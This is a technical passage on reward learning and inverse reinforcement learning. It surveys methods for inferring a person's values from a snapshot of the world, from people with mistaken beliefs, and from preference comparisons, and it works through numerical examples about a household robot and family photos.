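This is the same sum as before, except that the only observation is the final state. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room is informative because relatively few ways of crossing the room leave it intact. An undamaged carpet reveals little because it would look the same whether or not anyone cared about it.

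Suppose the robot arrives after the mother has made ten trips past the hall vase and finds it intact. If she cares about the vase, she avoids knocking it over with probability 0.9 per trip. If she is indifferent, that probability is 0.5. The vase survives all ten trips with probability 0.9^10, or 0.349, if she cares and 0.5^10, or 0.00098, if she is indifferent. The likelihood ratio in favour of caring is about 357 to 1.

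Now add an even chance that nobody lived in the house before the robot arrived. In an empty house the vase survives for certain, whatever the owner's values are, so the ratio becomes

(0.5 × 0.349 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.00098 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.674 / 0.500,

or about 1.35 to 1. The vase is now hardly any evidence about what the owner values. It is mainly evidence about the house. If caring and indifference are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the house was empty rises from 0.5 to about 0.85. Even a 1% chance of an empty house lowers the ratio from 357 to about 32. A used coffee cup in the sink would bring it back up, although a cup has nothing to do with vases.

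### The algorithm and its tests

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), starts from a guess at the feature weights and considers every past that could have led to the present state. For each past, it calculates how ordinary IRL would adjust the weights if that past were the observed behaviour. It then averages these adjustments according to how probable each past is under the current guess, and repeats with the new weights. The algorithm requires information about which features matter, how long the person has been acting and how actions change the state. Without the last, it could not separate what the person caused from what would have happened anyway.

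The researchers tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions left something out. The robot added its inferred reward function to the one in its instructions. They compared this robot with one that only followed instructions, one penalized for any change to the features of the starting state, and one penalized for making other states harder to reach.

| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
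|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the route | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instructions mention it | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instructions omit it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
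| Vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because that kept the train in the same place. In the third, RLSP saw two apples in a basket and went on to pick more. In the battery tests, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so RLSP inferred that the person wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because both preferences explain the missing battery almost equally well.

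RLSP failed the last test because the person would never have gone near the vase anyway, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. When the researchers no longer told RLSP where she had started, it did avoid the vase, because one possible starting point was a door from which the shortest route would have broken it. Knowing less about the past improved RLSP's behaviour here only because the added possibilities happened to include such a route.

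The assumed length of the past also matters. In the vase example, each trip multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8, so a learner that assumed 20 trips instead of ten would get a ratio of about 127,000 to 1. In the grid worlds, assuming too short a past made RLSP's estimate of the person's reward function uncertain. Assuming too long a past preserved its conclusions about what to avoid but weakened those about what to do, because picking only two apples in 100 time steps, for example, suggests that the person didn't want apples very much.

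Some preferences leave no trace of this kind. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but RLSP would not infer this because people did not put the oxygen there. The researchers also doubt whether a robot should act on tasks it has inferred, since it might carry out one of those instead of the task it was given.

### Simulating the past in larger environments

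Considering every possible past is feasible only when there are few states. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample pasts instead. Their version, Deep RLSP, trains one network to guess which action led to a given state and another to guess the state before that action. Together they let the algorithm run backwards from s₀ to a plausible earlier state. From there it simulates forwards, using the behaviour its current reward function would produce, and adjusts the weights in the direction

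(average feature counts going backwards) − (average feature counts going forwards).

If the current reward function favours breaking the vase, the forward runs end with a broken vase, while the backward runs, which start from the present, contain an intact one. This difference lowers the reward for broken vases. Another network learns the features from examples of the environment, because a single state contains too little information to choose them.

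The tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The researchers trained a policy on the true reward function, took between one and 50 states from its behaviour, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. For a two-legged "cheetah" that should run forwards, Deep RLSP's policy earned an average true reward of 4,591 when given one state and 6,917 when given ten, compared with 13,236 for the original policy. These averages cover only three training runs each.

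A much simpler method, which rewards states that resemble the observed ones, did better in some of these tests. When the cheetah had to run backwards, the simple method scored 12,443 from a single state, and Deep RLSP scored 5,730. The state includes the speed of each joint, so a single state already shows which way the cheetah is running, and the past adds little. In the pole-balancing test, where the maximum score was 1,000, the simple method scored 6 and Deep RLSP scored 303. An established imitation method that was also given the actions scored 1,000 on that test but failed at running in either direction.

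Simulating the past had a clearer advantage with less obvious skills. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg and move slowly forward, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to copy a jump closely. The simpler methods that ignored the past learned nothing resembling either skill. The researchers judged the results by watching videos, because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

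Lindner and colleagues found it hard to train networks that were good enough at simulating backwards in time, and accumulating errors limited the simulated pasts to at most ten steps. They also assume that one person produced the state. But a family's home results from several people interfering with each other's actions, so a vase on a high shelf may reflect the parents' wishes or a compromise with a toddler.

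Both snapshot methods also assume that the learner sees the whole present state. If it sees only part, it has to sum over possible presents as well as possible pasts:

P(o | R) = Σ_s P(o | s) × P(s | R).

For the robot in the hall, P(o | s) would have to allow for a vase that looks intact from the front but is cracked at the back. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a network that estimates the state from past observations, but they did not test one.

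The assistant also sees the family's laptop at only one moment. Thousands of duplicate photos on a nearly full disk could mean that the family wants to keep them, or that nobody has had time to sort them. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about a messy room whose owner is too busy to clean it. To tell these explanations apart, the assistant needs to know how long the sorting would take and what else the family had to do. If nobody knew the duplicates were there, their presence on the disk doesn't show whether anyone wants them.

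## What if the person being observed is uncertain or mistaken about the world?

Suppose the mother sometimes walks to a small shop with irregular opening hours. Let p be the probability she assigns to the shop being open, w what a visit is worth to her, and c the effort of the walk. Setting out is worth p × w − c to her, and staying at home is worth 0. p × w is 0.9 if she is 90% sure that the shop is open and a visit is worth 1 point, and also if she gives it a 45% chance and a visit is worth 2 points.

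With a cost of 0.5 and softmax choice at β = 1, her probability of setting out on any given day is as follows:

| | Visit worth 1 | Visit worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the shop is open with probability 0.9 | 60% | 79% |
| She thinks the shop is open with probability 0.45 | 49% | 60% |

After enough days, the learner can rule out the combinations that predict 79% and 49%. The two that predict 60% remain however long it watches, and if they were equally plausible at the start, they stay equally plausible. Watching her in the rain doesn't help, because rain lowers the value of the walk by the same amount in both cases.

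The product is enough to predict her walks, but an assistant that acts for her needs w itself, because it may have better information about the shop than she does. Suppose the household robot has phoned and found that the shop is open. An errand with a penalty of 1.5 points is then worth running if a visit is worth 2 points, but not if it is worth 1.

Outright mistakes cause the same trouble. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can contains tuna. If the learner already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

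### When the learner knows what the person saw

In 2011, Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim extended IRL to people who don't know the state. Their approach treats the person as an agent in a POMDP, with her own belief about the state. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two versions, one where the learner has the person's complete policy and another where it has only recordings of her behaviour.

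If the learner has a record of what the person did and observed, it starts from her initial belief and runs a filter over the record to work out what she believed at each step. It then treats these beliefs as states and applies ordinary IRL, looking for a reward function under which her actions were good given what she believed at the time. For example, the mother who deleted the originals under a green light would no longer look indifferent to them.

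Saqur and colleagues point out that Choi and Kim assumed full access to the probabilities with which actions change the state, which the learner needs for the filter. The learner also has to find good behaviour for each candidate reward function. This is much harder in a POMDP than in a Markov decision process, because the best action may depend on the entire history of observations. According to *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), most earlier work could handle only tens of states.

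Their own method reaches tens of thousands. It searches for policies that depend on the latest observation and a small memory, rather than planning over all possible beliefs. It improves the policy through a series of linear approximations, and accepts each new version only after checking it against the exact equations. The result may not be the best policy overall, only better than similar ones. To score the demonstrator's behaviour under a candidate reward function R, the method computes

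Σ_t δ^t × Σ_s b_t(s) × R(s, a_t),

where b_t is the demonstrator's belief at step t, a_t is the action and δ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The learner looks for a reward function and a policy whose expected score matches this one. On a pursuit game with 36,361 states, the part of the method that searches for policies found a good one within the hour allowed, while an established solver found none.

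Djeumou and colleagues also tested what happens when the demonstrator knows more than the learner. In a small maze, the learner could sense only the walls next to it. It learned either from a demonstrator with equally limited senses or from one that always knew its position. After watching the better-informed demonstrator, a learner without memory earned 57% less, and one with memory earned 18% less. A demonstrator that always knows its position has no reason to stop and check where it is, so its behaviour offers little help to a learner that must. Giving the learner an explicit rule to avoid the maze's trap cells with a probability of at least 0.9 almost removed the loss. In a harder game, where the player had to reach an exit without being seen, the method failed to learn the task without such a rule.

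These methods take the person's beliefs as given or calculate them from a record of what she observed. They therefore suit a person who is uncertain but reasons correctly from known evidence. They don't cover a mother who thinks a flashing green light means "copying" when it means "disk error". There is also seldom a record of what a person looked at in her home.

### Inferring beliefs, preferences and biases together

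If the learner doesn't know what the person believed, it can treat her belief as one more unknown. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by five things: her initial belief about the state, the utility she attaches to each outcome, how reliably she picks the better option, how strongly she discounts the future, and whether she foresees the effect of that discounting on her own later choices. Calling all five together θ, they apply Bayes' rule:

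P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and steps of a day, the person prefers $100 now, valued at 100, to $110 tomorrow, valued at 55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, valued at about 3.4, to $100 in 30 days, valued at about 3.2. When the 30 days have passed, she will change her mind and take the $100. A naive person doesn't expect this reversal, while a sophisticated person does and may take precautions.

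The test world was a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. In one scene, a character sets off along the shortest route to the café, comes to a donut store on the way and goes in. He may have given in to temptation. Or he may have wanted donuts all along and skipped the branch nearer his starting point because he didn't know it was open or liked this one better. In the other scene, a character takes a longer route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

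The model keeps more than one explanation open. In the second scene, if the character was confident that the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a great deal. If she wasn't, her route isn't evidence of whether she likes them. The calculation preserves this connection between belief and utility, so a learner that later gets evidence of what she knew can immediately revise its estimate of what she likes. The connection is even tighter in the shop example, where learning that the mother's p was 0.9 would fix w at 1.

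Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the characters had accurate information and had seen them choose the café before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, people had no such information and wrote their own explanations, with 31 people responding to the first scene and 40 to the second. The three leading explanations for each scene were the same for the model as for people, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both. Temptation is less probable because it works only within a narrow range of utilities. The character has to like the café better than donuts, but not so much that the donuts no longer tempt him.

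In a third experiment, 50 people watched a character choose donuts twice and the café once. Under a model that ignores temptation, these choices would imply that he prefers donuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. This match is weak evidence, because the participants' figure had a margin of error of 7 points, so they could have been evenly split. An invented character also has no true preference to check against, so the experiments measure agreement with human judgement rather than accuracy. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

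Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others a theory of mind, and they call this style of calculation Bayesian theory of mind. Its best-known experiment, by Chris Baker and colleagues in 2017, used food trucks on a campus. A hungry student can see a Korean truck in the nearer of two parking spaces, but a building hides the farther one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which isn't in the scene. The model gives the same answer by simulating what the student could see from each point and how that would change his beliefs. Its estimates were close to people's ratings, and closer for desires than for beliefs. A version that assumed the student knew from the start which trucks were there fit the ratings less well.

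The student's route shows that he prefers Mexican food to Korean and Korean to Lebanese, but not how much he prefers Mexican food. Walking on was worthwhile if the probability of finding the Mexican truck, times the extra enjoyment, exceeded the effort of the walk. He would have taken the same route if he thought the truck was probably there and liked Mexican food slightly more than Korean, or if he thought it was unlikely to be there but liked Mexican food much more.

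Researchers have begun to use language models to apply this reasoning to ordinary text. In AutoToM, a system presented by Zhining Zhang and colleagues in 2025, a language model reads a story, proposes beliefs and goals that a character might have, and estimates how likely the character's actions would be under each. The system then applies Bayes' rule, and adds more variables or earlier events if the answer is still uncertain. This removes the need for a hand-built grid world, but errors in the language model's estimates pass directly into the result. The test questions have correct answers only because the designers decided what each character had seen, whereas a family's messages come without known answers to check against.

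### Mistaken ideas about how the world works

A person can know the present state perfectly and still be wrong about what her actions will do. Suppose the grandmother steers the household robot by remote control. She thinks it turns more slowly than it does, so she holds the button too long and the robot hits the sofa. A learner that assumes she understands the controls will infer that she wanted the robot to hit the sofa.

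In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine published a method for such cases. The learner first watches the person perform tasks whose goals it already knows, such as driving the robot to a marked spot. It then looks for a model of the controls under which her actions would have made sense. It can use this model to infer her goals in new tasks. It can also correct her commands as she gives them, by working out where she expected a command to take the robot and issuing the command that takes it there. The researchers tested this with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game and report that the corrections helped.

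The method needs the practice tasks because, without known goals, the learner couldn't distinguish a grandmother who hits the sofa because she misjudges the turning speed from one who hits it because she dislikes it. The method also assumes that her misunderstanding stays the same from one task to the next, although people usually learn from repeated mistakes.

Neuroscientists have a related problem, because an animal cannot report its goals or its assumptions. In 2020, Zhengwei Wu and colleagues proposed inverse rational control to infer both from behaviour. The researcher defines a set of POMDPs that differ in how the animal thinks the world works and in what it finds rewarding or costly, calculates the best behaviour for each, and finds the one that best fits the animal's actions. The animal counts as rational if it acts well according to its own model, even if that model is false. The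 fitted model also estimates the animal's belief at every moment, which researchers can compare with its brain activity. Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forager with an artificial brain, where they knew the right answers. Neural recordings could provide a check on the inferred beliefs that does not depend on behaviour, but a family's assistant has nothing comparable.

Beliefs about how things work also determine much of what people want. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets a flu shot because she believes it lowers her risk. An IRL system could easily infer that she finds vaccination itself rewarding. It would then have no basis for predicting that she also values other protection against flu, or that she would lose interest in a vaccine that didn't work. De Font-Reaulx proposes that learners represent why a person values something, using a network of the causes and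 effects that the person believes in. The paper gives a formula for this but reports no experiments.

### What choices can and cannot determine

Economists have studied the same inference for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. In this tradition, the randomness in softmax choice represents facts that the person knows and the observer doesn't, such as her mood that morning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and set out what behaviour identifies. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, then with β = 1

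log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

where Q is the total value the person expects from an action, including everything that follows it. Behaviour therefore reveals only differences in Q, and each Q combines rewards with beliefs about the future. By Rawat and Rust's count, a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 321 unknown quantities, almost all of them beliefs about how actions change the state. The choice probabilities supply 20 numbers.

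Even if the learner knows the person's beliefs and discount factor, it must also know the reward for one action in each state to calculate the other rewards exactly. Economists often use an option such as doing nothing or leaving as this anchor. In the shop example, the anchor is staying at home, which is worth 0. If the cost is known to be 0.5 and p is known to be 0.9, walking on 60% of days implies that a visit is worth 1.

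Without an anchor, many reward functions fit equally well. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the learner can replace R with

R(s, a) + δ × Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s),

and the predicted behaviour doesn't change. The replacement pays the person for entering certain states and charges her for leaving them, so the additions cancel over time. But this works only for the transition probabilities P that went into the formula. If the world changes, two reward functions that explained the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour. A wrong anchor causes the same problem, and a perfect fit to past behaviour gives no warning of it.

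An extreme example is to set the reward for each action to log π(a | s). For the mother, this gives log 0.6 for walking and log 0.4 for staying at home. This reward reproduces her behaviour perfectly but doesn't depend on the shop, so it predicts that she will keep walking there on 60% of days after she learns that the shop has closed for good.

If the learner knows the rewards instead, it can infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, in which a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Given that reward, where players serve shows how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. Even then, the researchers had to restrict the form of these beliefs. For the mother, a known w of 2 would imply that p is 0.45.

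If the learner knows neither the person's beliefs nor their values, it can only identify a set of combinations of the two that fit the person's behavior. Economists usually address this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate those probabilities from data and use them as the people's beliefs. This assumption may be reasonable for a bus company that has replaced engines for thirty years, but it is wrong for a mother who trusts a faulty light, because it rules out the error that the learner needs to detect.

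Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem either. A sensible explanation for a complete list of what the mother does in every situation is that she has ordinary values and makes ordinary mistakes. But the list also fits a perfectly rational mother who only wants to do what is on it, a mother with no values who follows it out of habit, and a mother who wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

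The absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Each consists of the shortest description of the list plus a line or two. A full account of her values and how she acts on them determines the list, so it can't be much shorter than that description. Simplicity can therefore favour the sensible explanation only slightly, if at all. Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to favour the absurd ones, because the sensible explanation has to specify which of her actions are mistakes.

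People infer each other's values all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann say they can do this because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they don't get from observing behaviour. Their argument doesn't show that good assumptions are hard to find. Evans and colleagues excluded the absurd cases just by giving utilities only to restaurants and assuming softmax choice. But someone has to supply such assumptions, and more recordings of behaviour can't test them all.

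### More than one environment

Rawat and Rust report a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) that a learner can identify a person's rewards up to a constant if it observes her in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough. Her values must be the same in both, and the learner must know what she believes about each. If she has the same misconception about both environments and the learner doesn't know about it, the second environment may not help.

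Some changes in the mother's belief don't help the learner tell the two cases apart. Suppose the shop opens half as often in winter and she halves her estimate. Then p × w is 0.45 × 1 in one case and 0.225 × 2 in the other, so the products are still equal. To separate the cases, something has to change her belief to a value the learner knows.

### Knowing what she saw

Suppose that on some days the mother can see from her window that the shop's lights are on, so p is close to 1. She will then set out 62% of the time if a visit is worth 1 and 82% if it is worth 2. If the higher value is correct, about 33 such days would typically bring the odds in its favour to 20 to 1.

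This works only if she looked out of the window and took the lights to mean that the shop was open. A camera that records where she was standing doesn't show whether she did either. If she was looking at her phone on half those mornings, a learner that assumes she saw the lights will underestimate how much she values the shop. The learner also needs to describe the situation in terms she would use, since it can't assign her a belief about something she has no concept of.

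### Asking about beliefs

The learner could ask the mother how likely she thinks it is that the shop is open. Economists distrust plain answers and prefer to infer beliefs from bets, but bets also depend on how much a person would value the money in each outcome. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman who believes her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. If it would be worth three times as much, she will bet on his recovery at the same odds as someone who believes the chance is 25% and values money equally either way. Leonard Savage, who founded much of this theory, conceded in a letter that "the problem is serious".

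Tsakas's solution is to ask her about something else in which she has no stake. Suppose her husband is in a trial where he is equally likely to receive a new drug or a placebo, and nobody tells her which he got. The researcher asks how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't. Once his health outcome is fixed, she doesn't care which he received, so her bets on these questions reveal what she actually believes.

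Suppose she answers 25% and 56.25%. If μ is her probability of recovery with the placebo and ν her probability with the drug, then

μ / (μ + ν) = 0.25 and (1 − μ) / ((1 − μ) + (1 − ν)) = 0.5625.

Only μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3 satisfy both equations. Since a placebo changes nothing, μ is the belief she had before anyone mentioned the trial.

The method fails if the drug has side effects she would care about even after a recovery, or if she thinks the drug makes no difference. It also assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas describes a correction for people who don't. A report from a source that may be worthless can serve the same purpose as a trial. For example, the learner could tell the mother that a neighbour has said something about the shop, and that there is a known chance the neighbour was guessing.

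The main difficulty for an assistant is that these questions measure what a person believes now, but the assistant often needs to know what she believed when she acted. If it asks the mother after the photos are lost whether she had thought the copy was intact, she has a strong reason to say yes.

### Comparing sequences of events

The learner can also show the person short clips of what might happen and ask which she prefers. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, note that the usual model adds up the rewards within each clip and ignores what the person expects to happen afterwards. But someone who compares two chess positions will think about who is likely to win from there. They propose scoring a clip by

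Σ_t R(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),

where the sum covers the events in the clip and V(s_T) is the value the person expects from the future, given the state in which the clip ends. The probability that she prefers one clip to another is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these scores. The learner estimates R and V separately, so a false expectation can end up in V and leave R correct.

This would resolve the shop example. A clip that ends at the shop door, before anyone tries the handle, has an expected future worth 0.9 to the mother in both cases. A clip in which she buys something includes the purchase, which is worth 1 or 2. Her choices between clips of both kinds would reveal w, and dividing 0.9 by w would give p. The walk alone could not reveal w or p, because it shows what she tried to do but not whether she liked the result.

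Marklund and Van Roy prove that if R and V together reproduce all of a person's preferences between clips, then R ranks complete futures as she does, whether or not her expectations are accurate. The proof assumes that a reward function can represent her preferences between futures, and that she judges every clip as if the same imagined process continued it. In that process, the end of the clip has no permanent effect on how often each state occurs. The second assumption fits poorly with losing the only copy of the family photos, because that loss is permanent.

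They tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one, and so valued all the corners highly. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from each. The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future had more influence on the choices. It was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels out.

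The study used only simulated people, who chose exactly as the formula predicts. Marklund and Van Roy find that their model fails too if people instead judge each step by how far it falls short of the best available action and have mistaken beliefs about the world. The model also assumes that the person sees the full state throughout the clip. The simulated people were wrong only about what would happen next, but a mother watching a clip of the assistant deleting photos may be wrong about what has just happened.

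### When the learner knows better

Once a learner has separated a person's values from her beliefs, it still has to decide what to do when her beliefs are false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if he does so only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. Hoang would have the system serve the preferences that a better-informed person would have, which here means not helping him smoke.

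In the shop example, the robot can avoid the choice. If the mother stays home because she wrongly thinks the shop is closed, the robot can tell her it is open and let her decide. The smoker may have heard the facts many times and not believed them, so telling him again may change nothing. Overriding his choice would also require the system to be right about the facts and the reason he smokes. If he knows the risk but smokes because he enjoys it, a system that attributes his smoking to ignorance will work against what he wants.

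## How far does an error in the world model distort the learned values?

The figures in a learner's world model are usually estimates, and a small error in one of them can change what the learner does. On the cheaper backup drive, an intact copy has a 5% chance of becoming damaged each night. Suppose the assistant puts that risk at 1%. After green lights on four mornings in a row, it will put the probability that the copy is intact at 0.992, when the correct figure is 0.971. The two probabilities differ by only 0.021, but the deletion threshold of 0.990 lies between them, so the assistant deletes the originals, at an expected loss of about 1.9 points.

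An error in the world model can also distort the values a learner infers, because the learner uses the model to interpret people's judgements. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses this kind of error mathematically. The learner has records of observations and actions, and a person's judgements about which of two recorded courses of events was better. It runs a filter over each record to compute a belief about the state of the world at every step. It then averages the reward features over each belief, sums these averages across the record, and looks for the feature weights that best explain the person's judgements under the Bradley–Terry formula. An error in the world model therefore affects the beliefs, then the feature totals, and then the weights.

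Suppose the mother compares two weekends, and the assistant deleted the originals on both. The light was green on one weekend and red on the other. Starting from 0.8, the correct beliefs that the copy is intact are 0.923 and 0.364, so the photos are more likely to survive the first weekend by 0.559. If their survival is worth 4 points to her, the formula predicts that she will prefer the first weekend 90% of the time. (At the 100 points used earlier, she would practically always prefer it.)

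Suppose the assistant thinks that the light is green for 60% of damaged copies, when the true figure is 30%. Its beliefs are 0.857 and 0.5, which differ by only 0.357. To explain why she prefers the first weekend 90% of the time, it has to conclude that the photos' survival is worth 4 × 0.559 / 0.357, or about 6.3 points. More comparisons of these weekends would only make it more certain of 6.3. If it had instead thought the light was more reliable than it is, it would have undervalued the photos.

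### Why the latest observation is not enough

A simpler reward model would score the latest observation instead of the beliefs. Suppose today's light is green. If yesterday's was also green, the probability that the copy is intact is 0.955, and deleting the originals is worth −3.5. If yesterday's was red, the probability is 0.613, and deleting them is worth −38. A reward model that receives only today's light has to give both cases the same score, however many comparisons it learns from.

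Zolnouri and Cayci call this state aliasing. They say the same problem affects a language model that receives a user's text and clicks but not the user's beliefs and goals. A reward model that uses beliefs can tell the two histories apart, but it gives better results only if the beliefs are accurate enough, which depends on the world model.

### When errors in a belief fade

A filter builds each belief on the previous one, so an error in one belief carries over into the next. A wrong world model also adds a new error at every update. Whether these errors accumulate depends partly on how quickly past states stop affecting the present and how strongly each observation changes the belief.

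Zolnouri and Cayci measure both with Dobrushin coefficients, which *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) defines as the smallest overlap between any two rows of a table of probabilities. The coefficient for transitions is κP, which Boyen and Koller call γ. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same next state. The coefficient for observations is κΦ. It is 1 if observations reveal nothing about the state, and 0 if a single observation is always enough to distinguish some pair of states. For the light, the smaller probabilities are 0.3 for green and 0.1 for red, so κΦ is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

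The theorem requires that

α = (1 − κP)(4 − 3κΦ) < 1.

If so, the expected distance between the learner's belief and the correct one after t steps is at most

c × (1 − α^t) / (1 − α),

where c limits the error that one update can add and is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any event. Over time, the multiplier of c approaches 1/(1 − α).

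| | κP | κΦ | α | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State changes quickly | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | At most 2c |
| Four-state example from the paper | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.88 | At most about 8c |
| Both coefficients at one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | No guarantee |
| Photo example | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2.66 | No guarantee |
| Photo example with nightly repairs | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.42 | At most about 1.7c |

The photo example fails because damage is permanent, which keeps κP at 0.05. In the last row, somebody repairs each damaged copy with probability 0.8 every night, so yesterday's condition soon stops mattering. The guarantee is therefore hardest to obtain for irreversible losses, which the family has most reason to worry about.

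A higher κΦ lowers α, so the guarantee improves as observations become less informative. This is because a light that reveals little barely changes the learner's belief, so misinterpreting the light does little harm. But the theorem only compares the learner's belief with the belief that a correct world model would give, and both could be far from the truth if the light is useless.

Errors can stay small even when the condition isn't met. In the example with the 1% risk, the gap between the two beliefs never exceeds about 0.021 as long as the light stays green. Curtis McDonald and Serdar Yüksel proved in 2020 that a weaker condition, (1 − κP)(2 − κΦ) < 1, is enough for the error to fade if the world model is correct and only the starting belief is wrong. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) uses the same expression. It equals 0.75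 when both coefficients are 0.5, which meets the weaker condition. For the photo example it is 1.52, which is still too high.

### The bound on the learned reward

Suppose the learner has N comparisons, each record covers T steps, and the reward has d features. If the learner's beliefs are off by at most ε on average in every record, then apart from constants and logarithms, the error in the learned weights is at most

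√d / (ρ√N) + T × B × ε / √ζ + r × √ζ.

B limits the size of the features at each step, r limits the size of the weights, and ρ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve within those limits. The proof adds the small number ζ so that the calculation still works when the comparisons carry no information about some feature.

The first term comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and collecting a hundred times as many makes it ten times smaller. The second comes from wrong beliefs and the third from adding ζ, and neither shrinks with more comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly in proportion to ε, which makes the second and third terms proportional to √ε, so cutting the belief error to a quarter only halves them. The ε that the theorem can guarantee rises slowly with N, because the beliefs have to be accurate in all the records at once.

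More data for the world model can reduce ε. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that a version of expectation–maximisation that starts near enough to the true parameters gets close to them, even from records without states. So a learner that has misjudged the light needs more records of lights, because more of the mother's opinions won't correct the mistake.

Errors on features that hardly vary between the compared records count for little in the bound. If none of the weekends involved printed albums, the learned weight for albums could be badly wrong without adding much to the measured error. A corollary converts the bound into one on the error in a policy's predicted value, but the conversion divides by √ζ. This makes the third term equal to the largest error that the limit on the weights allows, so the corollary as stated excludes no error that the limit doesn't already exclude.

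### Tests on simulated data

Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately. In the first test, they changed the parameters of simulated world models with 20 states and compared the resulting beliefs with the correct ones over 25 steps. The gap rose at first and then levelled off. It was larger in models with a higher α and grew roughly in proportion to the change in the parameters.

In the second test, the researchers estimated the parameters of five models from 80,000 records of 200 steps each. After 20 rounds, the typical error was 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for a version that approximated unlimited data. The researchers had selected models that met the theorem's conditions, all with α close to 0.5, and they say the results don't show how often such models occur.

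The third test estimated reward weights from between 10 and 50,000 simulated comparisons. The researchers added belief errors of between 0.05 and 0.30 directly, without using a filter. The error in the weights fell as the number of comparisons rose, and it was generally larger when the beliefs were worse. Part of that second pattern comes from the measure, because ζ rises with the belief error, from 0.9 to 6.6, and a larger ζ makes the same mistake in the weights count for more. When measured by ordinary distance, the error in the weights was sometimes smaller with worse beliefs.

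The measured errors stayed below the bound, but the bound was too loose for this to be much of a test. At a belief error of 0.05, the two terms that don't depend on N already add up to about 8 with the paper's constants, while the limits on features and weights meant that no estimate could have been off by more than about 4. The bound would only rule out any possible errors if the belief error fell to roughly 0.01.

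The theorem also relies on strong assumptions, including a finite number of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It assumes that the true world model has the same mathematical form as the learner's. That form gives every transition a nonzero probability, so it can only approximate permanent damage. An extension covers neural networks, but only very wide ones whose parameters barely change during training. The analysis takes the recorded actions as given, so it doesn't cover a learner whose wrong beliefs lead it to act differently and collect different data.

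The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are based on correct beliefs. In the example of the two weekends, this means the mother reads the light correctly. If she misread it in the same way as the assistant, the two errors would cancel and the assistant would learn the correct value of 4.

### When the model of the person is wrong

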